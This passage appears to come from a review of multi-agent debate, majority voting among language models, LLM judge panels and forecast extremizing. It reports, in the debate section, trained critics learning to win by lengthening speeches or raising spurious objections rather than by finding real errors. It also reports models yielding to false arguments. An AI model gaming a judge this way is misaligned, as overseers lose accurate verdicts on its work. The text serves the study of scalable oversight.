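In the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted between 7 and 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected about the same share of correct ones, so criticism didn't make these judges reject solutions indiscriminately. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests they had largely adopted its judgment. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, showed signs of independent checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts examined when it had no critic, and in 16 to 31 per cent when it had one.

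Elasky and colleagues did not record what the judges believed about each problem beforehand, but they did test how the judges behaved when shown only a solution. Two of the judges that benefited from debate accepted too many solutions, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. Debate mainly led Claude Opus 4.5 to accept more of these correct solutions, which is the closest the experiment comes to persuading a judge that doubts a correct answer. A critic that is free to agree can support a surprising answer, but an opponent assigned to attack it cannot.

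Even in this format, a debater cannot fall back on a milder claim, because a program either passes its tests or fails, and a solution to the visual puzzle has to match a hidden grid exactly. The same is true of the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model wrote its own answers to mathematics problems. Testing whether debaters drift towards the judge's position would require questions with answers that vary by degree, such as forecasts or estimates. The experimenters would record what the debater believes in private, reward it for winning, and check whether the position it defends moves closer to the judge's.

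### Confident debaters

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and believe a debater who sounds sure of something false. The debaters' own confidence is a poor guide to which of them is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), when different models debated each other, their average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 73 to 83 per cent during the debate. The two sides' estimates should average 50 per cent, since only one side can win.

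Models' average estimate of their chance of winning also rose when they debated copies of themselves, from 64 to 75 per cent. Even models told that their chance was exactly 50 per cent ended at 57. If every debater claimed an 83 per cent chance and half of them lost, their average Brier score would be 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 per cent. A judge who gave weight to such confidence would mostly be rewarding noise.

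People who hear only one side can become overconfident too. In the consultancies about scientific developments, the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. For the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, where lower is better. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after hearing one adviser and slightly worse than they did after hearing a debate.

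Some evidence suggests that true answers are easier to defend. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often a judge sided with them, and each was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. Stronger debaters also made the judge slightly more accurate. However, developers had trained these models to be honest, among other things, which may have made false answers harder for them to defend. In debates about questions designed to catch models repeating falsehoods, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better as their general ability increased, while the debaters' results stayed about the same.

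Training can teach a model new ways to persuade the judge. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic according to its share of the judge's votes and at first set no limit on the length of its speeches. The judge favoured long arguments, so the speeches grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Such a judge rejects correct and incorrect answers alike, so a model gains nothing from answering correctly. Limits of up to 150 words corrected this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic similarly learned to win with spurious objections.

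### Scoring each challenge and rebuttal

Some systems score each challenge and reply separately rather than waiting until the end of the debate to reach a verdict. This could favour answers that make fewer points. Suppose a correct answer makes five specific points, a critic challenges each one, and the judge wrongly sides with the critic on 10 per cent of challenges. If these errors are independent, the chance that all five points survive is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a correct answer that makes only one point.

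*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate system for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each agent maintains a thesis made up of claims that rest on evidence, assumptions and definitions. Other agents challenge specific parts of it, and the defender can refute a challenge, concede it or put it off. A separate model, the adjudicator, then rates both sides' arguments from 0 to 1 for logic, ethics or a weighted mixture of the two. It upholds a side that leads by a set margin and otherwise leaves the challenge unresolved.

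Giovannelli and Kent measure each agent's performance by its average score over all its exchanges.

| Verdict | Challenger's score | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge upheld | +1 | −1 |
| Rebuttal upheld | −0.5 | +1 |
| Unresolved | 0 | +0.25 |

A defender therefore gets a positive score whenever a challenge is left unresolved. In debates about free will that the adjudicator judged on logic alone, it upheld the challenge in 58.6 per cent of exchanges and the rebuttal in 33.5 per cent, and left 7.8 per cent unresolved. At those rates, defenders average about −0.23 per challenge. An agent whose claims were so vague that every challenge ended unresolved would average +0.25. An agent whose claims were definite enough to produce a clear verdict every time would have to win 62.5 per cent of challenges to match that.

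Challenging also carries less risk than defending. A challenger comes out ahead if it wins more than a third of the exchanges that the adjudicator settles, whereas a defender has to win more than half.

These scores only measure performance. While debating, the agents try to increase the strength of their thesis. Each claim has a strength between 0 and 1, read as the probability that it is true. If an agent has n claims with an average strength of s, its thesis has a strength of

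s × n / (n + 1).

An agent that loses a challenge has to weaken at least one part of its position, while one that leaves the challenge unresolved only has to record a new uncertainty. The formula for thesis strength also rewards retreating to vaguer claims, because they are safer. Two safe claims with strengths of 0.95 each give a thesis strength of 0.63, while bold claims with strengths of 0.6 each always give less than 0.6, however many there are.

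Giovannelli and Kent include some rules that discourage empty claims. A thesis with only one claim can't exceed 0.5, which gives agents a reason to make more claims, though several safe ones are enough to satisfy this rule. Agents must also give at least one prediction for each claim, stating what result would count against it, and challengers may attack claims that can't be tested. This second rule addresses vagueness more directly. It does less for a specific but improbable claim, since the agent's strength still depends on how likely the claim seems.

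In one published exchange, an agent playing a believer in the supernatural rated the claim that a non-physical soul exists at a strength of 0.6. The challenger replied that this was too high for a new kind of entity without replicable evidence. The adjudicator scored the challenger 0.8 and the defender 0.3, reasoning that a claim with a very low prior probability needs stronger evidence. The experimenters had told it to reason this way, and a rational judge would do the same.

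In another exchange, the same character retreated from its claim that moral responsibility implies free will. When the challenger pointed out that people also hold corporations responsible, the character answered that it had meant only responsibility in the deepest sense. The adjudicator ruled that this shifted the goalposts and upheld the challenge by 0.9 to 0.4. But before the next round, the character could write the narrower claim, which was easier to defend, into its thesis. The procedure therefore penalises a retreat only if it happens during an exchange.

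Sweeping claims could also lose when the other side made them. The agent playing an empiricist defined a statement about the physical world as meaningful only if someone could test it. Its opponent objected that nobody could test that definition, and won 0.9 to 0.3.

Over ten debates judged on logic alone, the average strength of the supernaturalist's thesis fell from 0.53 to 0.35, while the empiricist's fell only from 0.50 to 0.46. The supernaturalist abandoned many of its metaphysical claims and turned to evidence from neuroscience, and by the end its position was hardly recognisable. When the adjudicator judged on ethics alone, it left 73 per cent of the challenges unresolved, both theses ended at 0.52, and the supernaturalist had the higher performance score in nine of the ten debates. The adjudicator's standards, as well as the arguments, therefore affected which claims were easiest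 to defend. Nobody can check which side is right about free will, so the experiment can't show whether the supernaturalist gave up bold claims that were right or just bad ones.

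## Votes and discussions among several models

Many systems use a vote instead of a judge. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, and a program picks the most common answer, sometimes after the models have read each other's replies. This puts uncommon answers at risk, such as "Mercury" when most voters say "Venus", rather than hedged ones.

### When a majority finds the truth

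If five voters each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority will be right 98 per cent of the time. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, holds only if the voters are better than chance. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

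The theorem also needs independent errors, and copies of one model don't have them. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of questions, but has learned a popular mistake on the other 40 per cent and is right only 15 per cent of the time there. Its overall accuracy is 60 per cent. A majority of five copies is right 61 per cent of the time, and a thousand copies would do no better. On the questions with a popular mistake, accuracy falls from 15 per cent for one copy to 3 per cent for a majority of five, because voting usually discards the model's less frequent answers, even when they are correct.

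When there are more than two options, the right answer doesn't need half the votes to win. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that if the right answer is more probable than any other, it becomes almost certain to win as the number of independent votes grows. By the same reasoning, if "Venus" is the most probable answer, a large enough vote will almost certainly choose it.

A majority vote will still favour a bold claim whenever most voters make it. Suppose five models put the chance that a ceasefire will last a year at 95, 95, 95, 60 and 50 per cent. A vote would return 95, the most common answer, although the average is 79. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that even a weighted vote can return only an answer that some voter gave, so it couldn't return a compromise such as 79. If all five models instead put the chance at 55 per cent and had to vote yes or no, the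 result would be a unanimous "yes", which sounds much more certain than 55 per cent.

### How often the minority is right

In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), He, Qiao and colleagues had three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answer 1,754 benchmark questions and discuss them for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, or 25.5 per cent. That share was lowest, at 14 per cent, on questions about what a pronoun refers to and highest, at 47 per cent, on one set of common-sense questions.

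Always siding with the lone model would have gained those 175 answers and lost up to 511 others. To do better than the vote, a system has to recognise which minorities to trust. GPT-4o read the transcripts and overturned 164 votes, 70 rightly and 94 wrongly. This was better than chance, since overturning 164 votes at random would have been right about 42 times, but it still lowered overall accuracy because GPT-4o sided with the minority too often.

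A small statistical classifier did better by intervening less. He and colleagues trained it on 22 features of each discussion, such as how much agreement each side's reasoning had attracted. It overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy from 74.3 to 76.0 per cent. They chose its threshold separately for each benchmark to get the best result, so the true gain is probably smaller. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points.

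### Yielding to numbers and yielding to reasons

Giving way to a majority can be sensible. Suppose four voters are each right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and one disagrees with the other three. If their errors are independent, the three are right with a probability of 69 per cent, so the lone voter should switch. If the three are copies that always make the same errors, they count as one voter, and each side is equally likely to be right. Agreement among copies of a model therefore looks like stronger evidence than it is.

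Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested small teams of models on logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The models argued about one character at a time and could then revise their answers. Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4 per cent of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure, but a model in a wrong majority had also got the puzzle wrong by itself, and may have been unable to solve it.

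Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers kept the 1,040 that had complete records and on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. In 37 per cent of the 5,200 cases, the copy changed its answer after reconsidering alone. In 29.3 per cent of the remaining cases, it adopted another copy's answer when it saw only the answers. In a further 487 cases, it changed its answer only when it also saw the reasoning.

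| What it took for the copy to switch | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Yielding to reasons was no safer here than yielding to numbers. The comparison is a little unfair to reasoning, because the last row contains only cases in which models had not yielded under the other two conditions. Over all 5,200 cases, individual accuracy was 44.5 per cent with answers alone and 45.9 per cent with reasoning added.

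A single correct answer had little influence against three wrong ones. When Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the four other answers were right, accuracy was 5.6 per cent with none, 14.0 with one, 61.2 with two and 89.2 with three.

False arguments can also persuade models. In another experiment, the researchers told a model that it had previously given the correct answer and showed it one other answer, which was wrong. They used cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time when no argument came with it, and 87.0 per cent of the time when a plausible but false argument did. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the rate rose from 20.0 to 37.2 per cent, and for Qwen3-Plus from 23.4 to 54.4 per cent.

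Hao and colleagues gave an instruction encouraging independence to the copies most likely to switch. The instruction reduced both harmful and helpful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### What a model keeps when it gives in

A model that joins the majority may still compute what it needs for its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to that answer on 8 per cent of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25, Qwen3.6-27B on 39 and Llama-3.1-8B on 90.

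Ni and Zou then searched the internal activity of the models that had given in. In three of the four, the intermediate step behind the original answer was clearly detectable more often than an unrelated one. In the fourth, Llama, it was barely detectable until the researchers hid the model's earlier answer. Strengthening the signal for that step brought back the original answer in up to 41 per cent of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B, but not in the other two models. These results show that the models still represented a premise for their first answer, but don't prove that they privately believed that answer.

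In unscripted discussions, these internal "votes" were generally no more accurate than the stated ones, so developers may gain little by counting them instead. After one round, the internal votes were right 69 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the stated votes were right 71 to 81 per cent of the time.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer raised the share of questions on which it gave in to its peers from 8 to 89 per cent. The content of the peers' statements also mattered. When the peers named the right country and then a wrong capital, three of the models, including Llama, gave in on at most 8 per cent of questions, while Gemma gave in on 24 per cent.

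### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

Choi and colleagues compared a simple vote among five copies of a model with nine kinds of discussion that also ended in a vote. They tested two small models from 2024 on seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 per cent alone, 76.9 with a vote and between 65.5 and 73.8 with discussion. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0 alone, 72.4 with a vote and at most 69.9 with discussion. With Qwen, discussion did worse than the vote almost entirely because of simple arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99 per cent and discussion 43 to 84. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged about 73 per cent with both the vote and the best form of discussion.

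They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each of five agents has six counters for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. After each round, each agent adds one counter for every answer given, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the agent can expect to have nine counters for the right answer and six for the wrong one, which is still 60 per cent. A particular group may drift towards either answer, but discussion doesn't improve beliefs on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

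The proof treats every reply as a vote and ignores the argument in it, so it partly assumes its conclusion. But Hao and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment where the copies did see each other's reasoning. Majority votes over all 4,900 questions were right 76.2 per cent of the time at the start and 77.35 per cent after the copies had reconsidered alone. The votes were also right 77.35 per cent of the time after the copies had read each other's reasoning, which used 57 per cent more text.

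The logic puzzles are the main counterexample. On the smallest puzzles, the average model solved 35 per cent before discussion and 77 per cent after it, and on the largest it went from 23 to 45 per cent. Wu and colleagues did not test models reconsidering alone, so some of this gain may come from working through the characters one at a time. Still, a correct deduction is easier to check than a fact, so reasons may help most on these puzzles.

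Some schemes strengthen the consensus. Choi and colleagues tested one rule that had agents keep any answer matching the previous round's majority, and another that made them adopt the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both rules raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from about 73 to 76 per cent, which was only about as good as a simple vote. When the researchers instead used the answer key to lock in every right answer as soon as it appeared, accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 per cent. Part of that increase comes from giving agents more attempts, but the increase also means that ordinary discussion loses right answers that an agent had found.

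### Panels of judges

Developers also use several models together as judges. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of sceptic, advocate and subject expert. The three judged whether a text supported a claim, discussed their verdicts once and then voted. Across six sets of claims, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. But the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the panel. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model, the panel's 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

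The advocate and the expert on the panel tended to make the same errors, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93. Their second-round arguments were usually close to what the panel had already said. Ji concludes that discussion mostly moved the threshold for accepting a claim and added little new evidence. On one set the panel accepted more of the supported claims, and on another it rejected more of both the supported and the unsupported ones, so it was not consistently more cautious. Hedging in the judges' explanations had no detectable relation to whether their verdicts were right.

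Judges can reject nearly all supported items when each item combines several claims. In one of the sets, each item joined four claims and counted as supported only if all four were. The single judge accepted 0.2 per cent of the fully supported items, and the panel accepted 3.8 per cent.

Panels of different models should have less correlated errors. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a judge's verdict changed when two answers swapped places. A panel of three strong models was slightly more consistent than its best member, changing its verdict on 6.7 per cent of easy pairs against 7.2, and on 24.5 per cent of hard ones against 25.0. Having copies of one model discuss the answers usually made verdicts less consistent, and raised the rate for one small model from 12.9 to 33.4 per cent on easy pairs. A panel that always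 preferred the vaguer answer would get a perfect score on this test, because it measures consistency rather than accuracy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares panels' answers with a known truth. The researchers gave some judges a true belief about the general topic and others a false one, then had them read a debate and discuss it among themselves. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a right minority gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those in a wrong minority were corrected 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, right minorities gave up their answer 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones were corrected 27.8 per cent of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0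 per cent.

### Does discussion make groups more extreme?

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they often come to lean further that way. Psychologists call this group polarization. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) reports that hundreds of experiments have found such shifts, some towards more risk and others towards more caution. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an event in Colorado where liberal participants moved to the left on three political issues and conservative ones moved to the right.

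One explanation is that members of such a group mostly know arguments for their own side, so discussion gives each of them more arguments for it. Simulated agents in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) behaved this way, and clusters of like-minded agents became more extreme. Gabbay and colleagues propose instead that the more extreme members can form a majority more easily, and that this majority then moves the group toward its view. Either way, the shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who discover that others have separate reasons for the same view should become more confident in it.

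The little evidence on language models suggests the opposite. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), agents rated an issue, discussed it and agreed on a position, and none of the three baseline versions polarized the group. When the initial ratings were most spread out, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the agreed position moved 0.58 points towards the centre of the scale. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether the groups became more or less accurate.

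### Asking voters what others will say

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, is meant to find the right answer even when only a minority of voters give it. Each voter gives an answer and also predicts how others will vote. The winning answer is the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Suppose 65 per cent of voters say the closest planet is Venus and 35 per cent say Mercury. Venus voters expect 90 per cent of people to agree with them. Mercury voters know that Venus is a common mistake, and expect 75 per cent to choose it. The average prediction for Venus is 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 75, or about 85 per cent, which leaves about 15 per cent for Mercury. Mercury got 35 per cent, more than predicted, so the rule chooses Mercury.

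The rule works because voters are unsure which answer is right. Suppose they all understand that Venus would get 95 per cent of the votes if it were right and 65 per cent if it were not. Since nobody is certain, every prediction falls between 65 and 95. The actual vote for Venus is therefore lower than the average prediction if Mercury is right, and higher if Venus is right. The rule can also choose the majority answer. Venus would have won if Mercury had got 10 per cent of the votes against a prediction of 15.

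However, the rule requires some voters to know both the truth and the common mistake. If copies of a model have all learned the same error, their votes will match their predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the rule did worse than a majority vote among language models, although a modified version usually did better than both. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested another variant on a panel of three models that marked students' work, but treated the results as exploratory.

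### Paying forecasters to match a median

Reciprocal scoring deliberately rewards agreement. Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody can settle soon, such as the chance of human extinction by 2100. It scores forecasters on how closely they match another group's median forecast. The argument for it is that if the other group consists of capable people who are trying hard, and the two groups can't communicate, the best way to predict that median is to think carefully about the question. Without this method, forecasters might have no financial reason to make an effort, because there is no outcome to score them against.

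The obvious objection to the scheme is that it rewards forecasters for guessing the consensus. How serious this is depends on how many others will find the same evidence. Suppose a sound but little-known argument should raise a forecast from 10 to 40 per cent. If 60 per cent of the other group find the argument, their median is 40, and a forecaster who knows the argument does best to report 40. If only 40 per cent find it, the median is 10, and the same forecaster does best to report 10. The scheme therefore gives full credit for an insight if most of the group will have it, and otherwise none. It doesn't favour moderate numbers as such, since a forecaster does best to report 97 per cent if that is the group's median.

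The defence is weaker for copies of a language model. A copy can match the others' median just by giving its usual answer, even if that answer contains an error they all share. The median of a group of people, or of models with different training, would be a better target.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A vote can also let a minority win by giving some voters more weight. If the voters' errors on a yes-or-no question are independent and a voter is right with probability p, the best weight is

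log(p / (1 − p)),

as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains. A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. The better voter should therefore prevail even against five of the others, whose weights add up to 2.03.

Developers can also apply weights during a discussion. In the model of discussion in *Remember and Reweight* (2026), four agreeing answers with a weight of one half each have the same influence as two answers with full weight.

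Developers often have only the voters' own confidence to guide them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared plain votes with votes weighted by confidence, both before and after the voters read a debate. Half the beliefs assigned to the language models were false, so the models' accuracy started near 50 per cent.

| Voters | Plain vote, before and after the debate | Weighted vote, before and after the debate |
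|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% → 53.8% | 52.5% → 55.3% |

Among people, the weighted vote was the most accurate method tested, but most of the improvement came from the debate. If there were 72 groups, which would fit the percentages, weighting gave the right answer in only two more of them. Neither gain for the language models was statistically significant. With seven copies, the weighted vote was right 62.1 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 56.3 per cent for the plain vote. The researchers suggest that confident minorities outweighed the majority more often in the larger panels.

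Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confident voters are right more often. The people in this study were right in 61.3 per cent of their judgments after a debate, and in 74.0 per cent of those they made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But the judges on Ji's panel were right about 58 per cent of the time when they reported a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 62.9 per cent of the time when they reported between 0.6 and 0.7.

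*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which votes weighted by the models' calibrated confidence did slightly better than unweighted votes or votes weighted by the confidence they originally stated. Each model's accuracy on similar questions would be a sounder basis for the weights, but developers can't measure it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

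## Why averaged forecasts are often too cautious

Giving some people's forecasts more weight can improve an average, but no weighted average can go beyond the most extreme forecast in the group, even when the evidence justifies going further. Suppose two people start out thinking an event has an even chance. Each then sees a different piece of evidence that triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, so each says 75 per cent. Someone who saw both pieces would triple the odds twice, to 9:1, and say 90 per cent, but any weighted average of the two forecasts is 75 per cent.

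If both people saw the same piece of evidence, 75 per cent is right. The two forecasts would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the average is too cautious.

Here a cautious forecast is a moderate one, since a bare probability has no hedged wording or vague content. A judge who took the average as the standard would call a forecast of 90 per cent overconfident, even from the one person who had seen all the evidence. Reciprocal scoring would reward that person for saying 75 per cent instead.

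Averaging is still better than relying on one forecaster. Suppose each piece of evidence points the right way three times in four. The two forecasters will lean the same way on 62.5 per cent of questions and be right on 90 per cent of those, although their average forecast is only 75 per cent. On the other questions their forecasts average 50 per cent, which is correct. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.188 for one forecaster alone, 0.164 for the average and 0.150 for someone with all the evidence.

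Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that if individual forecasters are calibrated but don't always agree, any weighted average of their forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate (how often such events happen overall). Ranjan and Gneiting had already proved this for probabilities, and Satopää and Ungar extended it to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. Medians have the same problem. If several people with different evidence all say 90 per cent, the median is 90, but the combined evidence supports a higher number.

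### Random error and missing evidence

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) trace this excess caution to two causes. One is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose two forecasters would both say 95 per cent, or odds of 19:1, if they made no mistakes. One makes the odds four times too high and says 98.7 per cent, while the other makes them four times too low and says 82.6 per cent. Their average is 90.7 per cent, because there is much more room for error below 95 than above it.

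The median avoids this effect. Averaging the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probabilities arguably avoids it too. Log odds are 0 at 50 per cent and have no upper or lower limit, so the two errors in the example cancel and the pooled forecast is 95 per cent.

The other cause is missing evidence, which also affects the median and the average log odds. Forecasters who have only some of the evidence sensibly stay closer to the middle. The group as a whole knows more than any member, but the average of their forecasts still includes each member's allowance for what they didn't know.

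In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) built a theory around this second cause. They assume that forecasters disagree because they use different information. Statisticians had often treated forecasts as noisy measurements of one true probability, in which case averaging is the natural way to reduce the noise.

In one of their examples, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads on one flip. Each should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should be 4/5.

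Their full model replaces the flips with a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against, and each forecaster sees part of it. The less these parts overlap, the more the average needs extremizing. Unless everyone has the same information, extremizing the average slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. Satopää and colleagues expect the best amount of extremizing to be larger for big, diverse and expert groups, and smaller when the members work together or the problem is hard.

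### How far to push

The usual way to extremize is to multiply the log odds by a factor d. If p is the pooled forecast and q the extremized one, then

log(q / (1 − q)) = d × log(p / (1 − p)).

In the opening example, a factor of 2 turns 75 per cent into exactly 90 per cent. Five people with five separate pieces of evidence would need a factor of 5. If they all had the same piece, the factor would be 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

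In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for an extremizing factor that is safe to use when nobody knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They chose the factor that gives the pooled forecast the best worst-case performance, however the information is spread among the forecasters. It is 1.29 for two forecasters and approaches √3 (about 1.73) for large groups. With five forecasters, a plain average is guaranteed to achieve at least 34 per cent of the improvement on the base rate that all the evidence together would allow. Extremizing raises that guarantee to 41 per cent.

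The adversary is restricted to cases where, roughly, each further piece of information adds less than the one before. Without this restriction, no method of pooling can guarantee anything. For example, suppose two people each see a different one of two coin flips and have to forecast whether the flips match. Both will say 50 per cent, and no factor can recover the answer from those two forecasts, although together the two people know it.

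Neyman and Roughgarden's result is about forecasts of quantities. In their example, economic growth is normally 3 per cent, and three models forecast 3.5, 1.5 and −1 per cent. The average is 1.3 per cent. Multiplying its distance from the normal rate by 1.42, the factor for three forecasters, gives a forecast of 0.6 per cent. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) proposed using the same factors on log odds, which the proof doesn't cover.

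With a factor of √3, a pooled forecast of 0.70 becomes about 0.81. Whether this helps depends on how often events with a pooled forecast of 0.70 happen.

| How often such events happen | Expected Brier score of 0.70 | Expected Brier score of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of the time | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| 70% of the time | 0.210 | 0.222 |

The possible gain and loss are equal, and the two forecasts do equally well if the events happen about 76 per cent of the time. Extremizing is therefore a bet that the forecasters had different evidence, and only a record of past forecasts can show whether it is a good bet.

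The formula also assumes a starting point of 50 per cent. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20 per cent of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 per cent. The formula would push the forecast down towards 0, but the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the forecast should go up. If two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30 per cent, their combined evidence supports about 42 per cent. The remedy is to multiply the forecast's distance from the base rate, measured in log odds, instead of its distance from 50 per cent.

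### Results from people's forecasts

Sevilla tested these methods on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The pooled forecasts in the table give more weight to recent predictions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate of 36% for every question | 0.230 |
| Average probability | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Average log odds | 0.116 |
| Average log odds, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 |
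| Average log odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 |

Averaging log odds instead of probabilities improved the score by 0.006, and extremizing, or pushing the average further from 50 per cent, improved it by another 0.005. Baron and colleagues' two causes therefore seem to matter to a similar degree. Both gains are small compared with the improvement from consulting forecasters at all.

Sevilla used Neyman and Roughgarden's factors, which nobody had tuned to these questions. A factor of 1.55, which Sevilla chose to fit the data, scored no better when used to push forecasts away from 50 per cent. The best result in the table is less secure because it uses a base rate that nobody knew until the questions were settled. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data rather than theory.

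Extremizing can also fail when the individual forecasters are already too confident. Thousands of forecasters in a three-year geopolitical tournament were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point after training and teamwork. Extremizing can still help when overconfidence is that small, but the average of a very overconfident group could already be too bold.

Teamwork also reduces the need for extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) cites Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing did little to improve the forecasts of teams of superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments. These teams were good at sharing information, so each member's forecast already reflected much of what the others knew.

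### When the average is too bold

Lichtendahl and colleagues show that a pooled forecast should sometimes be less extreme than the average. Suppose two experts are forecasting whether a borrower will default. Both start by considering every default rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, and each then sees the results of two earlier loans. One expert sees two defaults and forecasts a 75 per cent chance of default. The other sees one default and one repayment and forecasts 50 per cent. The average of their forecasts is 62.5 per cent.

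If the experts saw four different loans, three defaulted and the right forecast is 67 per cent, so the average needs extremizing. But if one of the defaults was a loan both experts saw, there were only three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast is 60 per cent. The average is then too high because it counts the shared default twice. If both experts had said 75 per cent after seeing one loan in common, the right forecast would be 80 per cent. So when experts agree, their average can need extremizing even if their evidence partly overlaps.

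Lichtendahl and colleagues then combined three statistical models' forecasts of defaults on about a million home loans and of faults in about 73,000 used cars. Their method moved the average away from the base rate in about 80 per cent of cases and towards it in the rest. It beat the simple average only slightly, with a logarithmic penalty of 0.2327 against 0.2347 for the loans and 0.2925 against 0.2966 for the cars. Some of that gain came from giving better models more weight. An older extremizing method that ignores the base rate made a weighted average slightly worse for both the loans and the cars.

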